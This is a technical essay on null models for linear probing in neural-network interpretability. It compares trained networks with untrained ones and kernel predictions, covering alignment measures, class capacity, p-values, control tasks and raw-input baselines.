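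Centring makes a big difference in deep ReLU layers, where all inputs share a large common component. In the four-corner example, the tenth random layer's kernel has an eigenvalue of 3.60 for the constant, 0.15 for each coordinate and 0.11 for whether the coordinates agree. Suppose training raises the eigenvalue for agreement tenfold and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Relative change | Alignment of initial and trained kernels | Alignment with the agreement label |
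|---|---|---|---|
| Without centring | 27% | 0.96 | 0.03 before, 0.29 after |
| With centring | 414% | 0.62 | 0.46 before, 0.98 after |

An uncentred alignment of 0.96 would suggest that training had hardly moved the network. George and colleagues used the uncentred version, so their figures may understate the movement. The common component does not affect a probe with an unpenalized intercept, so the centred values are the relevant ones.

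The null model can fail for a particular property even when the centred alignment is high. The section on predicted accuracy describes a random ReLU layer with 100-dimensional inputs. If training raised the eigenvalue of one of its quadratic patterns to that of the linear ones, the centred alignment between the initial and trained kernels would be 0.995. Yet with 1,000 probe examples, the predicted error for that pattern would fall from 91% of its variance to about 0.1%. The alignment would stay high because the 100 unchanged linear patterns dominate it.

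Alignment with the property's label does reflect this change, rising from 0.0006 to 0.10. A value of 0.10 looks low for a property that a probe can read almost perfectly, but alignment is close to 1 only if the property accounts for nearly all the variation in the layer, and a probe can be accurate without that. Label alignment is therefore better for comparing a layer before and after training than for judging how readable a property is.

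Chou and colleagues observed a related failure. They varied how well untrained two-layer networks separated clouds of points, and the label alignment of the activations ranked the networks in the wrong order.

Other common measures are even less informative about a probe. The relative change in the weights, $\lVert W_T-W_0\rVert/\lVert W_0\rVert$, doesn't show whether the weights moved in a direction that affects the activations on real inputs. The share of ReLU neurons that keep their on-or-off state doesn't reflect changes in how strongly the active neurons respond. NTK alignment can stay near 1 while the activations change completely, as in the network with one neuron.

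### Measuring the arrangement of classes

Chou and colleagues propose a measure that is closer to what a linear readout does. The examples in each class produce a cloud of activations. They divide the classes at random into two groups, project the clouds onto a random subspace, and check whether a linear classifier can separate the groups. The capacity is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions the subspace needs for the groups to be separable. If 10 classes need 20 dimensions, the capacity is 0.5.

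Capacity also comes with an explanation. It is approximately

$$\frac{1+1/R^2}{D_c},$$

where $R$ is the radius of a typical cloud compared with its distance from the origin, and $D_c$ is the number of dimensions the cloud occupies. A radius of 1 and ten dimensions give a capacity of 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, and halving the dimension raises it to 0.4.

In two-layer networks trained on clouds of points, capacity distinguished between levels of feature learning better than accuracy, weight change or label alignment did. Chou and colleagues also extend Ba and colleagues' analysis of a single gradient step to classification. They prove that capacity increases with the learning rate and that test accuracy increases with capacity.

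The geometry also helps explain the drop in CIFAR-100 probe accuracy. When feature learning was extreme, the CIFAR-100 class clouds grew in radius in VGG-11 and spread over more dimensions in ResNet-18.

Capacity averages over all ways of dividing the classes, so it can be high even when the one division a probe is trained on is hard to decode. It also requires discrete classes, so it cannot be used for continuous properties such as latitude unless the researcher bins them.

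A large change in any of these measures doesn't imply a better final layer. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. The networks whose initial weight matrices had low rank changed the most during training, but they ended with about the same capacity as the others. They changed more because their untrained activations separated the classes less well.

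## How the prediction compares with measured networks

A researcher can test the null model directly by computing a network's kernel, predicting a probe's accuracy from it, and comparing the prediction with the accuracy of probes fitted to untrained copies of the same network. Simon, Karkada and colleagues made this kind of comparison for single random layers on real data and found close agreement. The evidence for deeper networks is less direct, because much of the work on image networks compares kernels with trained networks, and studies of language models measure probe accuracy on untrained copies without computing a kernel.

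### Kernels against trained image networks

In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) compared kernel regression with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They used three ReLU architectures: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons, an eight-layer convolutional network that flattens the image before its readout, and the same convolutional network with activations averaged over the image instead. For each, they computed the infinite-width NNGP kernel and NTK and solved the regression on the full training set with a tuned penalty. They trained the finite networks on squared error with a small learning rate.

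Regression with the NNGP kernel is the infinite-width null model for a last-layer probe that predicts the image's class. The fully connected network and the flattening convolutional network did worse than this null model, despite training on the task. Only the averaging network did better than its kernel. Whitening the images, which evens out the variance of different pixel patterns, brought that kernel to within one or two points of the network.

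The fully connected network may have learned useful features even though it was less accurate than the kernel. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several such networks, trained from different initial weights, the gap closed. A single network was therefore less accurate mainly because its predictions varied with the draw of the weights. The kernel also corresponds to a network with infinitely many neurons. A probe on an untrained network of the real width would have only 2,048 directions for tens of thousands of images, and the finite-width formula gives it a higher error. A trained network can therefore be less accurate than the infinite-width null but more accurate than a probe on its own untrained copy.

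The networks that people probe have usually been tuned for accuracy, and this tuning also moves them away from their kernels. A larger learning rate added one or two points of accuracy for the fully connected and averaging networks, and about five for the flattening network in its standard parametrization. Weight decay combined with early stopping added 10 to 15 points for the flattening network, which made it more accurate than both of its kernels.

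The NNGP kernel usually beat the NTK on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, even though the NTK accounts for the training of every layer. This fits the 100-dimension example, where the NTK also did slightly worse on quadratic patterns.

Exact kernels for convolutional networks take a lot of computation. For networks that average over the image, computing the kernel for all of CIFAR-10 took about 1,200 GPU-hours, and 32-bit arithmetic became too imprecise at around 10,000 images. For most architectures, estimating the kernel by averaging over random networks takes less computation.

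### Readouts of random image networks

In *Towards NNGP-guided Neural Architecture Search*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) wanted to predict, with little compute, which of about 423,000 small convolutional networks would train well. For each architecture, they drew random weights, ran up to 8,000 CIFAR-10 training images through the network, and took the inner products between the images' 512-dimensional activation vectors in the last hidden layer. They averaged these inner products over 1 to 32 draws and used the averages as the kernel in ridge regression.

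With one draw, this procedure is equivalent to a ridge probe on an untrained network, because ridge regression gives the same predictions whether it is computed from features or from their kernel. With 32 draws, it is equivalent to a ridge probe on the combined activations of 32 untrained networks, 16,384 in total. Park and colleagues therefore measured the null accuracy of a last-layer probe for each of these architectures, though they don't describe it that way. Their accuracies are slightly too high because they chose the best of 20 penalties on the same images they used to measure accuracy.

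The null accuracies predicted how the architectures would rank by accuracy after 108 epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the training images). They did this about as well as the networks' accuracies after 4 or 12 epochs, with a tenth of the computation. They were good predictors of whether a network would end up above the median, but accuracy after 12 epochs was better for identifying the top 20%, 5% or 1%.

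In a smaller check, with 1,000 architectures and only 100 training images, the rank correlation between null accuracy and trained accuracy was 0.336. If we ignore ties, null accuracy put about 67% of pairs of architectures in the right order. The NTK's correlation was 0.315, and it took more computation. Park and colleagues also sampled 10,000 architectures for ImageNet, using 8,000 training images, or eight per class, and report that null accuracy was informative about trained accuracy there too.

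A high probe score on a trained network may therefore partly reflect an architecture that would have scored well untrained. There were exceptions among architectures with few or no residual connections. These tended to have low null accuracy, which fits the kernel theory. In the kernel recursion, plain ReLU layers push inputs towards each other about twice as fast as residual layers do, which makes new inputs harder to label. Training can evidently correct this, since some of these architectures became competitive after long training.

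*Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (Amid, Anil and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result for ResNet-18. Removing its residual connections made a linear classifier on random features less accurate, but the trained network did about as well as before.

Each random feature Amid and colleagues used is the output of a separate random network, rather than one activation in a layer of a single network. They used 3,072 networks because a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. The product of a network's outputs for two images, averaged over random draws of the weights, is the NNGP kernel at the network's real width. The classifier therefore tests the average kernel rather than any particular random network. It was a logistic regression with a tuned penalty, and they repeated each experiment five times.

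- All the nonlinear architectures beat logistic regression on the raw pixels. Random linear projections of the pixels didn't, as we would expect from the toy example, where the nonlinearity did the work.
- The best features came from a small, shallow convolutional network, and larger ResNets did worse than smaller ones. Adding layers to a fully connected network didn't help.
- Wider fully connected networks gave slightly better features. The classifier had 3,072 features at every width, so this gain didn't come from extra directions for the readout.
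- Accuracy rose with the number of features for every nonlinear network. With so many more images than features, the finite-width formula predicts this.

The scale of the initial weights mattered a great deal for ResNet-18 but much less for the small convolutional network. Amid and colleagues don't explain this, but the recursion suggests a reason. The scale doesn't affect correlations in a plain ReLU network without biases. In a residual network, it changes the correlations because it changes how much each block adds relative to what the residual connection carries through.

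Researchers can also make mistakes with batch normalization. It subtracts an average activation and divides by a standard deviation, but in an untrained network the stored values are 0 and 1, so it does nothing, as Amid and colleagues point out. If a researcher lets it compute those values from the data instead, the kernel and the null accuracy both change.

Amid and colleagues conclude that some of the structure in a trained network is already present at initialization. The accuracies support this. One of their illustrations also shows that a classifier on random features groups the training images much as a trained ResNet-18 does. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were trained on the labels of those images, and the labels alone could produce much of the resemblance.

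These studies date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly concern small images. Wei and colleagues' later work on ResNets used the NTK, so it isn't a test of probes either.

### Probes on untrained text models

In 2018, Conneau and colleagues probed sentence encoders that had random weights, and Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman used untrained recurrent networks as a baseline. In 2019, John Wieting and Douwe Kiela classified sentences with random encoders. Three later works report results for transformers.

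*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many rarely active features. It includes an untrained model as a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains three probing experiments, on sentiment, parts of speech and places. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) look for word categories in the signs of individual activations, which isn't linear probing but is a useful contrast.

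| Task | Model | Null | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 two-way tasks on documents | Pythia-1B | Full reinitialization, one draw | 94% trained, 84% untrained |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT-base | Full reinitialization, 100 draws | No trained layer distinguishable from the null |
| Parts of speech | BERT-base | Full reinitialization, 100 draws | Only the middle trained layers above the null |
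| Coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Block reinitialization, 100 draws | Null $R^2$ falls from 0.45 to 0.38; trained layers slightly higher |
| Word categories, one activation at a time | Three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters | Full reinitialization, one draw | 0.76–0.84 trained, 0.60–0.68 untrained |

### Documents that share words

Full reinitialization gives every token its own random vector. Suppose a probe reads the average of a text's token vectors, before any layers. The inner product of two texts, divided by the width, is then approximately

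$$\Phi(x,x')\approx\frac{\text{number of matching token pairs}}{(\text{length of }x)\times(\text{length of }x')}.$$

For example, "the film was dull" has a correlation of 0.75 with both "the plot was dull" and "the film was superb", because it shares three of its four words with each. The kernel contains no information about what "dull" and "superb" mean. But given enough labelled reviews, a probe can learn that texts containing "dull" tend to be negative. It works like a classifier that gives each word a weight, except that the layer has to represent the whole vocabulary in only as many dimensions as it has neurons.

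This explains why the untrained Pythia-1B could do well on Karvonen and colleagues' tasks. They averaged the residual stream over up to 128 tokens, fitted a logistic regression to 4,000 examples per task and tested it on another 1,000. The tasks were to identify the profession in a biography, the category or sentiment of a product review, the topic of a news story, the language of a document and the programming language of a piece of code. Individual words or symbols give away many of these answers. For example, a text that contains "und" and "nicht" is almost certainly German.

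The word-matching kernel also implies that accuracy should vary a lot between tasks. Languages should be easiest to recognize, because texts in different languages share few words, and sentiment should be among the hardest. The published 84% is an average over tasks, so it can't test this prediction. It also comes from a single random draw of the weights, the one the model was later trained from.

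An accuracy of 84% may be only slightly better than a trivial baseline. At least 20% of the examples in each task are positive, so on a task at that limit, a probe that always predicts "no" would score 80%. The gain of ten percentage points from training is easier to interpret, since the trained and untrained models were tested on the same tasks.

Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 neurons, about half the number of probe examples. For squared loss without a penalty, the finite-width factor $P/(P-N)$ is therefore about 2, so the infinite-width kernel would probably overestimate the null accuracy. The formula doesn't strictly apply to logistic regression, but a logistic probe is also limited by having fewer directions than examples.

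### Sentiment in BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fits a linear probe to each layer of BERT-base to predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive, using the layer's activations averaged over the sentence. It uses 1,000 sentences with ten-fold cross-validation, so each fit uses 900 sentences and is tested on the other 100. The probes on every pretrained layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none is distinguishable from probes on 100 reinitialized copies of the network. Accuracy in the later layers does trend upwards compared with this null.

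Word matching explains the untrained copies' part of this result, since they can still pick up on words like "dull". But the experiment is too small to show that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment. BERT-base has 768 neurons per layer, so 900 examples is close to the error peak at $N=P$. Without a penalty, $P/(P-N)$ is 6.8, so for squared loss the part of the label that the probe can't express would inflate its error almost sevenfold. A good penalty removes the peak, but with a weak one, noise could hide a real difference between trained and untrained layers.

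More examples would help settle the matter, because with several thousand sentences the probe would be well past the peak and any advantage of the pretrained layers would be easier to see. Using fewer examples with a strong penalty would also help, because a trained layer that already places "dull" near "tedious" should need fewer labelled sentences than one that has to learn each word separately.

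### Parts of speech

The part-of-speech experiment classifies individual tokens instead of whole sentences. It fits a logistic regression at each layer of BERT-base, using 500 sentences from CoNLL-2003, a collection of annotated news text. Every layer is well above the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, and accuracy peaks in the middle of the network. Only the middle layers clearly outperform the 100 reinitialized copies, and by a much smaller margin.

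The other layers contain part-of-speech information, but so do randomly initialized layers, because residual connections keep the representations of two occurrences of the same word more similar than those of two different words. A probe trained on a sentence where "quickly" is tagged as an adverb can then tag it correctly in another sentence.

"Book" can be a noun or a verb, but its word vector is the same in both cases, so a probe needs information about the neighbouring words to tell them apart. Random attention adds information from the rest of the sentence, but if the query and key weights are small, it weights the words nearly equally, and its output depends little on which word came just before. The null should therefore do well on words that always have the same tag, badly on ambiguous words, and at chance on words absent from the probe's training data, and accuracy over all tokens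 combines these three results.

The kernel explains why the null's probe accuracy is high and why random layers don't destroy it. The peak in the middle layers comes from training, so the kernel doesn't explain it, and comparison with the null only makes it visible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding a task whose answer isn't linearly available from the tokens. Ambiguous words would be one way to build such a task.

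### Single words

The kernel of a fully reinitialized network predicts chance accuracy on single words that are not in the probe's training data. The control experiment in *The Signs Were Always There* comes close to testing this prediction.

Nalagatla and colleagues passed tokens through a model one at a time and recorded the sign of each activation in the residual stream. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, they looked for the single activation whose sign best separated the category's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. They call a category discoverable if its best activation scores at least 0.75.

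| Model | Trained score | Untrained score | Categories discoverable untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The untrained scores are above 0.5, which Nalagatla and colleagues attribute to similarities between input embeddings that survive the random layers. Chance is a simpler explanation, because a search over thousands of activations will find one that happens to fit any list of words. If a list has 50 tokens and the signs are random and independent, the best of 2,560 activations scores about 0.63 on average. The Qwen and Gemma scores are slightly below 0.63. Mistral's score is above it, but Mistral has a smaller vocabulary, which may have made more of the listed words unusable, and shorter lists are easier to fit by chance.

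The result therefore agrees with the kernel's prediction that untrained models have no information about the categories of single words. Together with the 84% on documents, it shows how much the null depends on the task. Both results come from full reinitialization, but only documents can share words.

The method used by Nalagatla and colleagues is an imperfect test of linear probes because it reads one activation at a time, while a probe could combine many. It also scores each activation on the same tokens used to select it, whereas a probe has to label new ones. Nalagatla and colleagues used only one draw of the weights per model, as did Karvonen and colleagues.

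### Places

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the earlier example of block reinitialization, predicts the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's residual stream, averaged over the tokens of each name, using ridge regression with ten-fold cross-validation. With random blocks, $R^2$ falls from about 0.45 at the embeddings to about 0.38 after the last block, averaged over 100 draws. The pretrained blocks give a slightly higher $R^2$, and by the final layers the difference is far larger than the variation between draws.

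When examples are plentiful, the infinite-width kernel doesn't predict the fall in $R^2$ from 0.45 to 0.38, even though random layers weaken contrasts. A residual connection adds the kernels of its two branches, so an infinitely wide stream would keep the embeddings fully readable and add some nonlinear features. With a tuned penalty, $R^2$ should then stay the same or rise.

The fall makes more sense at finite width. Pythia-160M's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the embeddings can already occupy all of them. The random blocks add their nonlinear functions to the same dimensions, where a linear probe can't fully separate them from the embeddings, so they act mostly as noise.

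A rough calculation treats each of the 12 blocks as a residual ReLU layer and assumes that the embeddings spread evenly over all directions. Under the kernel recursion with He initialization, so much of the stream would consist of nonlinear functions that $R^2$ would fall from 0.45 to 0.20 or lower. The measured 0.38 corresponds to each block adding a little under a tenth to the stream's variance, which is plausible because transformers often start with small block outputs. But the calculation ignores attention and normalization, and this scale was fitted to the measured result. Using the model's actual initial weight variances instead would give a real prediction.

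### What a quantitative test would take

No published study appears to have computed a transformer's conjugate kernel and compared the probe accuracy it implies with a measured one. The text experiments above, none of which computes a kernel, agree qualitatively with the theory, but this is weak support. Most of their results have a much simpler explanation, which is that random layers leave word identity readable, so a classifier can learn from a word such as "dull". The kernel is useful only if its quantitative predictions are accurate, such as how accuracy changes from layer to layer or with the number of examples.

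The test would be cheap to run on the sentiment experiment, which already uses 100 random copies of BERT. A researcher could do the following at each layer:

1. Compute the inner products between all pairs of the 1,000 sentences in each copy, and average them over the 100 copies.
2. Run kernel regression on the averaged matrix, with the same ten folds and a penalty chosen by validation.
3. Fit a ridge probe to each copy separately, choose its penalty in the same way, and average the 100 accuracies.

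The second step approximates the null accuracy of a much wider layer, with 76,800 neurons instead of 768, and averages over random attention patterns. A small error from the width of the individual copies remains. The difference between the accuracies from the second and third steps shows how much accuracy the real layer loses because of its limited width and the randomness of each draw. The finite-width formula separately predicts the loss from having too few neurons, so comparing its prediction with this difference could show that the formula is wrong.

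This would still leave the recursion untested, since the kernel comes from sampled networks. Testing the recursion would require calculating the kernel from the embeddings and initial weight variances, through attention, normalization and residual connections, and comparing it with the sampled matrix entry by entry. A mismatch is most likely in attention, because BERT-base has only 12 heads per layer and the theory assumes infinitely many.

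## Testing a trained network against the null and reading the result

Few real layers are wide enough for the kernel's prediction to stand in for random draws, so testing a trained network takes both.

### The procedure

1. State the claim, including the property and the layer. "Training made part of speech readable at layer 6" and "layers 1 to 6 compute part of speech" are different claims.
2. Pick the null that removes what the claim gives credit to and keeps everything else. Full reinitialization suits a claim about training as a whole, and block reinitialization suits a claim about the layers.
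3. Match the rest: the width, the layer, the pooling, the scaling of the activations, the range of ridge penalties, the split into folds and the number of probe examples $P$.
4. Compute the kernel's prediction on the same split.
5. Draw $B$ random networks from the model's own initialization distribution and fit a probe to each, exactly as for the trained network.
6. Compare the trained score with the random ones, and the average random score with the kernel's prediction.

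Mistakes in the third step are easy to make. If a researcher searches twenty penalties for the trained network but uses a default for the random ones, part of the difference in accuracy will come from the search. Scaling also matters, because trained layers often have a few activations that are much larger than the rest and dominate the inner products. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation removes that dominance and changes the kernel, so the researcher has to do it for all the networks or none of them.

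The null can also depend on where in a layer the probe reads. *Calibrated concept profiles* reports a median accuracy on the untrained model of 0.653 in the residual stream and 0.802 in the hidden units. The two medians cover different sets of concepts, so location may not explain the whole gap, but using one as the null for the other would be risky.

### The p-value and the increment

Let $T$ be the trained network's score and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores of the random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the Monte Carlo p-value

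$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of }T_b\text{ at or above }T}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the draws. If training had made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ ranks, so it would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$. This is the smallest p-value the test can give, and it equals 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100. Karvonen and colleagues and Nalagatla and colleagues each used only one random network, which makes the smallest possible p-value 0.5.

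The formula keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any $B$. A random network tested against other random networks will still reach $p\le0.05$ up to 5% of the time, so the claim in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that full reinitialization leaves no such artifacts is too strong.

Testing many layers makes false positives more likely. A Bonferroni correction for twelve layers lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 draws. A single test of whether any layer beats the null needs only 100. At each layer, this test subtracts the average score of all 101 networks, including the trained one, from each network's score. Each network's largest remainder across the layers becomes its overall score, and the formula is applied to these overall scores.

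A tiny p-value can go with a trivial gain, because the random networks' scores may hardly vary. If their standard deviation is 0.3 points, a trained network that scores one point above their average will beat nearly all of them. Researchers should therefore always report the increment, which is the trained score minus the average null score, with an interval from resampling the test examples. They should report it even if they also divide it by the null's standard deviation. In the Pythia-160M experiment on places, the final layers were about 25 standard deviations above random blocks, but this ratio would grow with width even if the increment stayed the same, because wider random networks differ less from each other.

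All of this concerns one trained network. A claim about a training method also requires several trained networks, because training runs vary too.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher has a transformer with 768 neurons per layer and wants to know whether layer 6 represents which cities are in Europe. She averages the layer's activations over the tokens of each city's name, fits a ridge classifier to 3,000 names and tests it on 1,000 others, half of them European. The probe is right 86% of the time. She then draws 100 random networks for each of two nulls.

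| | Full reinitialization | Block reinitialization |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel prediction | 60% | 86% |
| Average of random networks | 58% | 84% |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Draws at or above 86% | 0 | 9 |
| p-value | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| Increment | 28 points | 2 points |

Fully random networks do a little better than chance because some names share tokens, such as "San" or "burg". The trained network does far better than they do, so training made the property much more readable. But the trained embeddings already separate European names from the others, and in the block null, random layers on top of those embeddings do nearly as well as the trained layers. The researcher therefore has no good evidence that layers 1 to 6 work out where a city is.

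In both columns the random networks score two points below the kernel's prediction, which is what we would expect from layers of limited width.

Published results can depend on the baseline just as much. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) probed a multilingual BERT for parts of speech in eleven languages and measured how many bits of uncertainty about the tag remained. It compared BERT with two baselines that ignore the sentence. One is a one-hot baseline, which gives the probe only the word's identity, much as a fully random embedding table does. The other uses fastText word vectors, which are trained on ordinary text, so it resembles trained embeddings.

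| | Uncertainty before probing | With one-hot words | With fastText | With BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 bits | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Basque | 3.17 bits | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In Basque, BERT looks much better than the one-hot baseline, which encodes only word identity, and slightly worse than fastText's trained word vectors. It beat the one-hot baseline in all eleven languages but fastText in only five.

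### Reading each outcome

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained equal to null | Training added nothing that this probe can read | Whether the network has the property in another form, or uses it | Other sample sizes, a nonlinear probe |
| Trained above null | Training made the property more readable | Whether the network uses it | The raw-input score, interventions on the activations |
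| Trained below null | Training compressed the property | Whether it is weaker or gone | More probe examples, the probe's labels |
| Random networks off the kernel prediction | The kernel describes these networks poorly | What training did | Width, depth, scaling, the error peak |

A tie is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw a benchmark in training, notes that any negative probe result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable where the researcher looked. A tie can also depend on the sample size. Zhang and Bowman found that untrained recurrent networks nearly matched trained ones on part-of-speech tagging, but fell well behind when the probe had fewer examples. As derived earlier, when the probe uses the last layer to predict the label the network was trained on, whether a lazily trained network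 ties with its null depends on whether the examples outnumber the neurons.

Probe accuracy clearly above the null doesn't show that the trained network uses the property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes that inference as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and cites work by Ravichander and colleagues showing that probes can find properties that a model inherits from its embeddings and never uses. Testing for use requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. But removing a single direction doesn't test whether the network needs the property, as the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns, since other directions may also carry it.

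The increment also has a ceiling, so accuracy in *Calibrated concept profiles* couldn't show whether later training did anything. But the probe's median margin, which measures how far apart the probe places the two sides of a contrast, rose from 13.8 after 4 billion training tokens to 16.5 after 84 billion, then fell to 14.8 by the end of training.

A trained network can do worse than its null when training has weakened or removed the property, and more probe examples help only if the property was weakened. The probe's labels can also cause a low score. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) trained image networks on partly corrupted labels. With 80% of the labels corrupted, a linear probe on AlexNet, a convolutional network, classified test images better before training than after. But the probe was also fitted to the corrupted labels, and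 the trained layers had been adapting to those labels. Refitting the probe with clean labels would show whether the layers had lost information about the true classes.

The p-value remains valid when the random networks and the kernel disagree, because the random networks have the trained network's actual width and depth, but the kernel can't yet explain the null. If the random networks score lower than the kernel predicts, the likely causes are limited width, a high ratio of depth to width, or a weak penalty with $P$ close to $N$. Doubling their width should then bring them closer to the prediction. If they score clearly higher and the penalty is well tuned, a mismatch in weight variances, normalization or pooling is a more likely cause than limited width, as is an overlap between training and test examples.

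### Is a random network too easy to beat?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* rightly calls correcting for random networks a low bar. Almost any useful training should make some properties easier for a probe to read, and we learn nothing about the mechanism from beating a random network.

The null is still worth testing against because published methods sometimes fail to beat it. No layer in the BERT sentiment experiment beat it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoders, using baselines that keep part of the autoencoder at or near random values. The baselines scored 0.69 on a probing benchmark, against 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on feature interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour. Because the language model stays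 trained, these baselines are a null for the analysis tool rather than for the network. They do show that a good score on an accepted benchmark may require very little learning.

A researcher who finds full reinitialization too easy can use a stricter null, such as random blocks on trained embeddings or an early checkpoint.

### Should the baseline be the raw input?

Some researchers prefer to compare a probe with a classifier that never sees the network's activations. For text, this classifier commonly uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words or character strings and gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses strings of three to five characters as a control for its probes. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least ten percentage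 points. *Excess Separability* sets the most demanding standard by comparing the probe with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts.

A raw-input baseline tests whether the network makes the property easier for a linear probe to read, and a random-network baseline tests whether training does. Either baseline can score higher. In the four-corner toy network, a random layer already beats the raw inputs, so a trained network could beat them too without having learned anything useful.

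Random layers can also make a property harder for a probe to read, and then the random network is easier to beat than its input. This happened in the Pythia-160M experiment, where trained blocks that passed the embeddings through unchanged would have beaten the null without computing anything about geography. To support a claim about what the layers compute, the trained network should therefore beat both the random blocks and their input.

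For documents, a fully reinitialized transformer amounts to word matching in a limited number of dimensions, so TF-IDF will often be the harder baseline to beat. Requiring a fixed margin over the baseline, such as ten points, is harder to defend. A probe can't meet that margin if the TF-IDF classifier scores above 90%, and the margin may be too lenient for a property whose baseline is near chance.

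*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also compresses the trained activations to 64 random combinations and probes those. These combinations retain much of what training produced, so the result is not a chance baseline, as the paper warns, and it is not a substitute for probing an untrained network either.

### Can a layer contain more than its input?

Pimentel and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to probing. They assume that BERT never gives two words in different contexts exactly the same vector. One could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. On this view, looking for syntax in BERT makes no sense, because we know before fitting a probe that the information is there.

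The argument applies equally to an untrained network. Random weights also give different sentences different vectors, with probability one, so the trained network, the untrained one and the sentence all contain the same information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the best estimate of that information. But a perfect probe would be equally accurate on the trained and untrained networks.

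A null model for linear probes therefore has to be about how easy a property is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is reasonable to study, but say it is hard to define and that they know of almost no attempts to define it. One way to define it is by how well a linear readout with a given penalty predicts the property after training on $P$ examples. This definition is narrow, since a property that needs a nonlinear readout counts as hard to extract even if that readout is simple, but it is precise enough that we can use learnability to measure ease of extraction in an untrained network.

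Their own results show why ease of extraction matters. In Basque and several other languages, the probe did worse with BERT than with fastText, even though BERT in theory can't contain less information, because its vectors identify the word. They attribute this to limited training data, which means the information was there but harder to extract.

### Control tasks and description length

A probe can also score well because it is flexible enough to learn the labels by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a control task that assigns each word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can only memorize these tags. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on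 real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised real accuracy to only 97.3% and cut selectivity to 4.5 points.

A random-network null applies the same probe to a different network, whereas a control task changes the labels and keeps the network. Hewitt and Liang say their method complements random baselines, and their results with linear probes show why both are useful. Their untrained network has random recurrent layers on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings.

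| | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A probe on ELMo's second layer predicts parts of speech with almost the same accuracy as a probe on its null, but it is much worse at memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang infer that training must have produced something other than word identity that the probe uses. This is an example of two layers that give similar probe accuracy but represent a property differently.

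Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so selectivity penalizes memorization, even though knowing a language involves a lot of it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other evidence in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether accuracy on random tags is due only to the probe. The kernel gives a reason for the same doubt, because a probe can memorize words only to the extent that the layer distinguishes them. The layer's effect also appears in the table, where the same kind of probe scored ten points higher on the control task with the untrained layers than with ELMo's second layer.

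The random labels must also preserve any shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether patching them in will lead to a correct answer. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Position alone therefore can't explain their success. *Refit the Probe* shuffles the labels of whole sequences for a similar reason, and its control probes stayed at the accuracy that position alone gives.

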